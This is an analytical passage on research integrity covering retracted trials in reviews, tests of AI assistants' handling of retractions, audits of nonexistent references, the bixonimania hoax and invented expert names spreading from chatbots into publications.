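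Kataoka and colleagues did not recalculate any results, so their study doesn't show how many of the uncorrected reviews were wrong. Judging by VITALITY, most probably had the right direction and significance anyway, but readers can't know which ones did until somebody redoes the calculation.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, an article from July 2026, repeats the 5% figure immediately after the VITALITY results, describing it as the share of reviews that "actually corrected themselves". A reader could easily think the figure describes VITALITY's 847 reviews, but it matches Kataoka and colleagues' sample of 130.

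More recent work suggests that guidelines don't often cite retracted papers, but that they seldom mention the retraction when they do. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer matched the references of 20,553 guidelines against 63,047 retracted publications of every kind. They found 179 guidelines that cited a paper within five years after its retraction, and 107 that cited one more than five years after. Even if the two groups don't overlap, they make up only about 1.4% of the guidelines. They then read a random sample of 42 such citations. Two expressed some doubt about the cited work, and none mentioned the retraction.

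Besançon and colleagues could not find a retraction notice for four of the 42, so an automatic alert built on these data would raise some false alarms. Some respondents in The BMJ point out that alerts would also miss flawed trials that no journal has retracted, and others call it naive to expect a correction when no author, editor or publisher is accountable for making one. The experience with the 172 trials supports these doubts, since the journals had received detailed warnings and mostly did not retract the papers.

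Readers are also slow to react to retractions. According to BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions*, citations of a retracted paper decline by only 6.9% a year, and its claims are still accepted in at least half of the later citations. This is partly because retractions can be hard to find. Kataoka and colleagues note that PubMed sometimes takes a long time to show a retraction, and that some journals' pages hardly mention it. Alerts also have to reach the reviews that used the retracted trial. VITALITY needed sixty volunteers to establish which results depended on which trials, a job that better records could make unnecessary.

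### Whether AI research assistants notice

In tests so far, language models have been bad at checking references for retractions from memory, and assistants with web access have been better but unreliable. Checking a reference list against a database of retractions is repetitive work that software should do well.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three models without internet access could recognize, from memory, 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models received each article's title and abstract. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model recognized 29 (18%) and the worst 19 (12%). Of almost 49,000 answers about sound articles, only 28 wrongly called the article retracted.

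The models also tended to miss the same articles. All three missed 125 of the 161. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 98. By Thelwall's counts, a majority vote would have caught 23 retractions, fewer than the best model caught alone.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Metze and colleagues in which commercial chatbots did better but raised many more false alarms. The researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers,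 which suggests that they were relying partly on his reputation.

In both of these tests, the researchers asked about retraction directly, which a person using an assistant to write a review may never do. In an earlier experiment that Retraction Watch also reports, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned a retraction or concern.

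Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, ten of them among the most cited and five recently retracted. For each article, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why. A tool passed on an article only if it got all five right. ChatGPT 5 did best, passing on eight articles. The three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not pass on any.

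That is a strict standard, and 15 articles is a small sample. For reviews, it is more useful to know how often a tool put a retracted article into a topic overview or reading list without a warning. This ranged from two of the 15 articles for Microsoft Copilot to eight for SciSpace. The low numbers are hard to interpret, because a tool that failed to find an article scored the same as one that found it and excluded it. When the team asked Consensus the same question twice, the rating also changed about a quarter of the time.

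In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and put them to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but this doesn't show that it was cautious, because it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

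ChatGPT's warning rate was over 60%, while Kataoka and colleagues found that 77 of 86 reviews and guidelines gave no warning. This comparison is biased in ChatGPT's favor because reviewers who spot a retraction will often leave the trial out, and their reviews are not among the 86.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. Current assistants may well do better, especially if they look up retractions. Some evidence suggests that access to good data matters more than the model. MIT Technology Review asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to the research news site beSpacific. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and cited only five in a repeat test in August 2025.

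Retraction lookups can also miss papers that users upload themselves, as Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. A PDF saved before the retraction carries no notice, so an assistant that reads only the file can't detect that the paper was retracted.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calls for tests of automated research systems to account for retractions when scoring a system's work. That would be useful, because developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure. The paper's estimate of how errors compound is much weaker. It says that searching, writing and automated review together amplify the literature's bias toward positive results by a factor of 2.18. That figure is the product of three multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), which Chauhan assumed based on related studies and did not measure in any working system.

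## References to papers that do not exist

Several teams tried in 2026 to count references to papers that don't exist. Their results range from one reference in six to one in 24,000, mostly because they counted in different ways. The results vary this widely even though a nonexistent reference is the easiest citation error to define, since a work either exists or doesn't, and so should be the easiest to count.

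### Counting the excess

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

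The team looked only for titles that don't exist. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, accepting close matches. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

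Some of the unmatched references are to real works that the databases don't cover or whose titles the software misread. The unmatched references make up 1.54% of 111 million, or 1.7 million, which is too many to check by hand. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the unmatched share from before language models were widely used as their method's normal failure rate and count only the excess over it, without judging individual references. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024.

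| Source | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four sources gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team evidently scaled up the count from its 10% sample.

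Subtracting a baseline cancels errors that stay constant, such as consistently misreading certain titles, but not errors that grow. If authors began after 2022 to cite more sources that the databases cover poorly, the method would count these as invented. But other evidence points to language models as a cause. Across arXiv's subfields, the excess is higher where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers.

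Most affected papers contain only a few nonexistent references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. An editor who looks only for obviously fake papers will therefore miss most of the affected ones.

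### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that 2.2% of their references in August 2025 were nonexistent, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the nonexistent references that authors submitted got past moderation. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably catch these references mostly by rejecting papers that are bad in other ways.

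Peer review removes few of the remaining nonexistent references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. That figure doesn't cover papers that journals rejected. It may also be somewhat too high if the sample includes references to real but obscure works, which authors have no reason to remove.

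Journals that look for nonexistent references find them. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, Alison Johnston of the Review of International Political Economy reports rejecting a quarter of some 100 submissions in January because of fake references. The head of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, says the software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but if he is right, publishers already stop a large share of problem citations before publication.

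A journal's prestige is a poor predictor of whether its papers cite work that does not exist. Zhao and colleagues found clearly lower rates of such citations in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher rates in the bottom tenth, but no consistent trend in between.

### How a nonexistent paper gets a database record

Google Scholar extracts the references from every paper it covers and tries to match them to works it already lists. The librarian Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when there is no match, Google Scholar may create a record from the reference alone. Such a record has a "citation" label, a citation count and usually no link to a text. These records are useful for real works that exist only in print, but they also give nonexistent papers a listing, and the citation count rises with each author who copies the reference.

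People often check a reference by pasting its title into Google Scholar, and a hurried user could easily take one of these records for confirmation that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a reference had no real publication behind it but already appeared in Google Scholar because other papers had cited it. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four sources. Their own audit has the same weakness. They accepted any title that several papers cited, so the audit is more likely to pass a nonexistent reference as real if many authors have copied it.

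Searching the open web can fail in the same way. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, about a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognized the fake because it found a social media post exposing it. Newer models may do better, but the misleading pages are still online.

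Assistants that search a fixed database can avoid inventing references. In the design that Tay describes, the database gives each passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. Ordinary code then checks that the identifier belongs to a passage the search returned and replaces it with the full reference from the database. In Tay's own test of 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, the checking software flagged seven, all of which were real works with faulty details. That is encouraging, but finding no invented references in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, which is above every rate in Zhao and colleagues' audit. The design also doesn't ensure that the paper supports the claim.

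Tay notes that Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which many of these tools use, don't seem to create records from unmatched references. But loose matching can attach a reference for a nonexistent paper to a real paper with a similar title, which wrongly adds to the real paper's citation count.

### Why the Lancet audit found so few

In May 2026 The Lancet published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues that found a far lower rate. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team examined 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. They compared each reference that had an identifier with the record the identifier belonged to. They removed false alarms from the mismatches, then searched four databases for the remaining titles. If none had the title, they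 classed the reference as fabricated.

They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 papers. All but 246 of these papers had only one or two. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 was affected. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, a transposed digit that a later review could easily inherit.)

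Over the whole period, this is 0.004% of references, or one in 24,000. A fairer comparison uses figures from about the same date in both audits. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At their average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of checked references, still only a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August.

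Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million in their papers. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only with a made-up identifier or one belonging to a real paper. Most references to nonexistent papers should therefore be among the excluded 23%. For both audits to be right, about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to cite nonexistent papers, which is plausible.

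Topaz and colleagues also tried to avoid false accusations, so their filters must have excluded some fabricated references. They estimated that 91% of the references they classed as fabricated really were, but according to Practical Neurology, they didn't estimate what share of all fabricated references they caught. Their count is best read as a minimum.

### When almost every reference is real

Nonexistent references are so rare that it makes sense to be cautious about flagging them. A checker that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real references would raise about 97,000 false alarms among 97.1 million references. Even if it caught all 4,046 fabricated references, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

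More generally, let *π* be the share of references that are nonexistent, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With *s* at 100% and *f* at 0.1%, the share of flagged references that are actually fabricated is 4% in the Lancet audit. It rises to 73% at Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central and 95% at their rate for SSRN, so a checker that is very good on one collection of papers can be nearly useless on another. To reach 91% in the Lancet audit, the whole procedure could wrongly class no more than about one in 270,000 real references as fabricated.

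Existing tools fall far short of that without human help. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and Nature's journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, found that the flagged references in 22 were genuine, and couldn't determine whether those in the other 13 were real. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications of 2025 have an invalid reference. The journalists did not check the papers below the top 100, so the true number for this sample is probably higher.

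Language models used as checkers can be far worse. The Decoder reports that in tests of CiteAudit, a citation-checking tool, commercial models like GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations as hallucinated.

### A 17% rate that turned out to be 0.14%

In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms". Its author has since withdrawn that conclusion. The revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports that none of the 939 supposed phantoms is a fabricated reference.

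The software had mostly failed to read valid references. When it extracted digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign to papers, it copied extra text that stopped valid codes from working. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The first version contained per-paper statistics that İlter could not reproduce, and gave the study period as 16 months instead of four and a half.

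For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs, never treated a failed search as proof that a work didn't exist, and examined unresolved cases by hand. This time İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%; 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven were in two papers. Nine mixed real and invented details, for example a real paper's subject with made-up authors and an altered title. Automated comparison of author names caught only two of those nine.

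Fifty papers are too few to establish a general rate, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any audit that treats "not found" as "does not exist". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references were not hallucinations. Manual checks confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. This problem affects Zhao and colleagues less because their baseline contains the same kinds of failure, though they too had to extract references from PDFs for about 39% of arXiv papers.

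### Leading conferences

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one security conference (USENIX Security). Computer science publishes much of its best work at conferences. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored errors in the year or venue and small variations in names. Their software looked for each reference in several databases, then searched the web for any it hadn't found.

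The share of references that were likely hallucinated was usually below 1%. But a conference paper has many references, and about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two that were likely hallucinated. Some award-winning papers had them too.

GPTZero, which sells AI detection, had identified far fewer. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), it found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1.1%. Some of the difference comes from the wider definition used by Russinovich and colleagues, which includes real papers cited with the wrong authors. They also describe their cases as "likely" hallucinations, so the one-in-twenty figure is less certain than a count that people have verified.

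In one large scan, their software cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 42,000 papers that arXiv received in October 2026 would cost about $1,700. People would still have to examine the flagged references, which is the expensive part. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. The organizers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not disclose how many there were.

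### arXiv's penalties

arXiv announced a penalty in May 2026. Authors can lose the right to submit for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. After that year, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before arXiv will take it. Hallucinated references count as evidence, as do comments that the model left in the text and placeholder data that nobody replaced. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy in posts on X and not on a formal arXiv page. In July, arXiv's scientific director described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026), which reports that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers.

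Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The high threshold protects authors from false alarms like those in İlter's first audit, but it also makes the rule hard to apply to a paper with one doubtful reference among fifty, which is closer to the typical case.

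Since October, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month, according to Gooding (2026). Submissions had doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. The cap may slow some of the authors most likely to cite nonexistent work. Zhao and colleagues found that these authors on arXiv had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, but that their output had since grown almost twice as fast. The audit's arXiv data end in August 2025, before either rule, so they can't show whether the rules work.

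### Whether these references matter

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" in an interview with Retraction Watch. Topaz and colleagues did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. An invented source for a remark in the introduction may not harm the results.

Many cases do look harmless. The organizers of NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may only have asked a model to format a citation. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post that attacks this statement, describes such a case. A researcher gave a model a complete and correct list of references to reformat before a deadline, and the model added a nonexistent paper with the researcher as one of its authors. Topaz also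 thinks many papers with one or two fabricated references contain honest mistakes, and would correct these papers instead of retracting them.

Literature reviews are different because the papers they cite are their evidence. Naddaf and Quill report that Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist, would treat nonexistent references in a review as data fabrication when those references directly support its conclusions. In a review-like 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. According to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works, some of these citations already appear in other articles and in systematic reviews. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

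Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, though, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

Even an incidental nonexistent reference is a reason to be wary of the references around it. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers were more skewed toward prominent authors than those in similar papers, and the nonexistent ones are skewed that way too. A model may well have suggested many of the real references as well, and an author who didn't notice that one cited paper doesn't exist may not have read the others.

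Nobody has counted how many nonexistent references support a critical claim, so Hosseini's objection to the totals still stands. He is still worried about citations, but considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete ones a bigger problem than nonexistent ones. The figures support this, since the 8% rate of unsupported citations in medical writing is about thirty times the rate of nonexistent references in PubMed Central, although the first is a share of statements and the second a share of references.

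### Whether language models are to blame

Tay objects that nonexistent references are older than language models. Some of the papers citing the nonexistent work with 43 citations are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. People can create such a reference by merging two similar papers or copying a badly garbled entry, and others then copy it, as they copied the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. Tay admits that the citing papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

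The objection is right about the past but doesn't explain the recent increase. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pre-2023 rate, so their estimate excludes references that people invent at a steady rate. When Tay wrote in 2025, there were no good data on how much AI had added, but both large audits have since found a steep rise from mid-2024.

Language models may not account for the whole rise in nonexistent references. Topaz and colleagues could not determine causes, and they mention paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers, as another possible cause. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core authors on 11 papers from 2025 with 15 fabricated references on subjects like gene editing and gut microbes. An AI research assistant that searches the web can also find and repeat a false reference that a person created years ago. If the old reference is still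 too rare for Google Scholar to confirm, Zhao and colleagues' method counts the new citation as part of the rise, even though no model invented the paper.

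## A made-up disease and made-up scientists in the literature

Searching for a nonexistent paper will usually expose it, but a search doesn't help when a real paper describes something made up. In 2024 a Swedish team posted two papers about a disease they had invented, to find out whether chatbots would repeat it.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in language models. She describes her experiment in an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which discolored the eyelids and was caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts, the first in March 2024, and then two papers on the preprint server Preprints.org.

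The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went online on April 26. It put the disease's frequency at about 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on May 6 and described a randomized trial of blue light.

The team left plenty of signs that the papers were a hoax. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". The trial paper calls its participants "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". It mentions skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI, and its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is green to red. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are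 dated 2023, before the team invented the disease.

Later accounts make the jokes sound more obvious than they were. Osmanovic Thunström recalls a title about "A Real BS Design", but the actual title ends "an RCT with an r-BS design". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports, citing Nature, that at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The trial paper doesn't contain it. Anyone who read that paper's methods would still have realized it was fake, but the main giveaways in the abstract are the skin types and the wavelengths, which a dermatologist ought to notice but a hurried reader might miss.

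Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Nature in April 2026 how chatbots had responded to bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of his article, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light.

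Questions that describe only symptoms give better evidence than questions that name bixonimania, because a chatbot may accept a word it has no information about but can't produce that word by chance. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her supposed symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. It would have been useful to ask the same questions about a second invented disease that the team had never posted anywhere.

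### A journal cites the hoax

In November 2024 the medical journal Cureus published a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, a condition called periorbital melanosis, or POM. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time. The paper discusses this finding and says "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", citing the fake trial. It adds that research on the mechanism is underway, although the fake trial had only called for such research.

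The journal retracted the study on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after Nature contacted it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors cite three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and say they no longer have confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision. Their measurements of 250 patients didn't depend on bixonimania, but the editors evidently took the reference to it as a sign of how carefully the rest of the work had been done. Preprints.org withdrew the fake trial on April 10, nearly two years after posting it. The trial's page, now titled *Withdrawn*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content".

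Nobody has shown that AI supplied the citation. The retraction notice doesn't mention AI, and Osmanovic Thunström's explanation is that people have stopped looking critically at their sources. The fake trial has "Blue Light" and "Periorbital Hyperpigmentation" in its title, so either an ordinary search on the subject or an AI research assistant could have found it. The experiment therefore documents two separate steps, from the team's posts to chatbots and from a preprint to a journal. A full loop would also require a step from a chatbot to the journal, which is possible but undocumented.

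The experiment can't show how often this happens either. The team planted the disease on purpose, in an area of medicine where no real paper could contradict it. Press accounts mention several citing papers but identify only the Cureus study.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus citation led chatbots to present the disease as real more confidently, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after comparison, and Copilot and Gemini were already describing the disease as real seven months before the Cureus study.

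In March 2026, according to Tangermann, ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it said the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Several chatbots corrected their answers after the Nature article appeared. These corrections are only weak evidence of better judgment, because a chatbot that searches the web can now find articles exposing the hoax. A fair test of today's models would need a fake disease that nobody has exposed yet.

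### Two routes from the web to a model

Published text can reach a model through retrieval or training. In retrieval, an assistant searches the web or a database when someone asks a question, and the model reads the results before it answers. In training, a developer collects and filters a huge amount of text, then adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts that text well. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007.

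Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment with Common Crawl in mind, though she notes that chatbots also use live information from the internet. The earliest answers probably came from live retrieval, because Copilot and Gemini discussed the disease in April 2024, within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally take months to collect text, train a model and release it. The blog posts were probably the main source, since the first preprint appeared only in the last days of April and the fake trial went online after the April answers.

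Errors from retrieval and training need different corrections. If an assistant relies on retrieval, its answer can change as soon as a page disappears or a correction ranks above it, and a user can ask for the source and open it. Errors take longer to enter a model through training, and they also take longer to remove. Withdrawing a preprint doesn't remove it from copies of the web that developers have already collected, or from models they have already trained. A model that answers from training also has no record of which document a claim came from, so it has to reconstruct any reference it gives and may get it wrong.

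Retrieval is the more immediate danger for literature reviews because one document can be enough to introduce an error. When a search for an obscure condition returns four results, all by one team, the model has no other sources to use, even though those four are a negligible part of the web.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Osmanovic Thunström's team put their invention on the web by hand. Language models also invent things that users then publish, and different users often get the same invention.

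In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) counted the names that models give to fictional experts. They tested nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, several of OpenAI's GPT models and one version of Google's Gemini. Each set of 30 prompts asked for one expert, a pair or a trio, with requests like "Write a brief bio for a fictional researcher who studies marine biology."

Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named its single expert Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, up to 23% of the time.

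Some names also tended to appear together. Sonnet 4 used both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers to the prompts for two people, and Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37%. Brzozowski and Chung say that such pairs occur far more often than chance would predict, but this is doubtful for Sonnet 4. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its 30 answers and Chen in 30%, so independent choices would put them together in 18%, or about five answers, compared with the actual seven. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions, which produced the pair 26 times when independent choices would have produced it about 13 times.

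The pattern has weakened. In the three Claude versions from 2026, Vasquez appeared in 6% to 23% of the answers about one expert. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but a change in the training data could also have caused it.

They then searched the web for the names. A former Spanish-language site about volcanoes now presents Dr. Elena Vasquez as having spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, and Dr. Marcus Chen as a veteran of eleven eruptions. Another site lists Vasquez as a logician at MIT, and a third, which uses stock photographs as staff portraits, lists her as a clinician. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a company whose founder and lead methodologist was called Elena Vasquez, and which sold medical research as human-written when all of it was AI-generated.

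Real people also have these names, so a name alone doesn't show that a scientist is made up. Brzozowski and Chung say that in each case they describe, they found nobody with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution, but they concede that some of the names might still belong to real researchers.

### The papers that carry the names

On ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers list their papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with the invented names. One lists Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors, although the names are typical of different companies' models. To check that the search engine wasn't simply showing them newer pages, they also counted pages that combined ordinary surnames such as Ramirez and Fletcher. The number of these pages stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The number combining the invented experts' surnames started at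 a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026.

The largest group is on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a working DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared with the invented names, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title is in Crossref, the main registry for journal articles. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 were attributed to journals that don't exist.

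These records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration agency's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Researchers often upload papers years after publishing them, so an old date is not suspicious by itself. But these papers had not been published earlier, and uploads had run at only one or two a month until March 2026.

Elena Vasquez, one of the names from the first experiment, is the most frequent author in the 1,655 papers, but she is on only 77 of them, or about 5%. None of the other most frequent authors, such as Liam Chen with 74 papers, was a favorite in the model tests. The evidence against most of these papers is the false journal and the false date. But Brzozowski and Chung had searched by journal title, so Vasquez's first place in the list is a good sign that the names came from a model.

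As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung write that the contamination "has not yet propagated". Semantic Scholar does list two other papers under the name Elara Voss. The Zenodo records remain a risk because any database that collects DOI records can import them. A checker that only tests whether a DOI works would also pass them all.

### Agreement without copying

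Normally, two unrelated documents that give the same unusual detail are good evidence for it, because people who make things up independently rarely make up the same thing. If the documents don't cite each other and share no wording, a careful reader will reasonably count them as two sources.

Language models undermine this reasoning. Two strangers can each ask a model to name an expert, get the made-up name Elena Vasquez, and publish it on unrelated sites. In the irrigation case, a patient reader could follow the citations back to the common source, but here the common source is a model that neither site cites.

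Suppose one site names an expert, and let *q* be the probability that a second site would give the same name if both had invented it. If a real expert would certainly appear on both sites, a match multiplies the odds that the expert is real by 1/*q*. For two people choosing from thousands of names, *q* might be 1 in 10,000, which makes the match nearly conclusive. If both sites used Sonnet 4, *q* is about 0.66, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Even with the later Claude Opus 4.7, for which *q* is 0.1, the factor is 10.

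The example is simplified. The invented experts' biographies disagree, so anyone who compares the volcanologist with the logician will become suspicious. But a reader or program that checks only whether the name appears elsewhere will find hundreds of results, much as Google Scholar can list a paper that nobody wrote. Invented facts and references could recur in the same way, and researchers can measure whether different models make the same mistakes.

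Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may soon be less useful for identifying which model wrote a text, because other models are now training on web pages that contain them. Different companies' models could then all produce the name Elena Vasquez because they had learned from the same AI-written pages.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning about this kind of training concerns "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. The text deteriorated, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Rare material disappears first because a finite sample often misses it, so the next model isn't trained on it.

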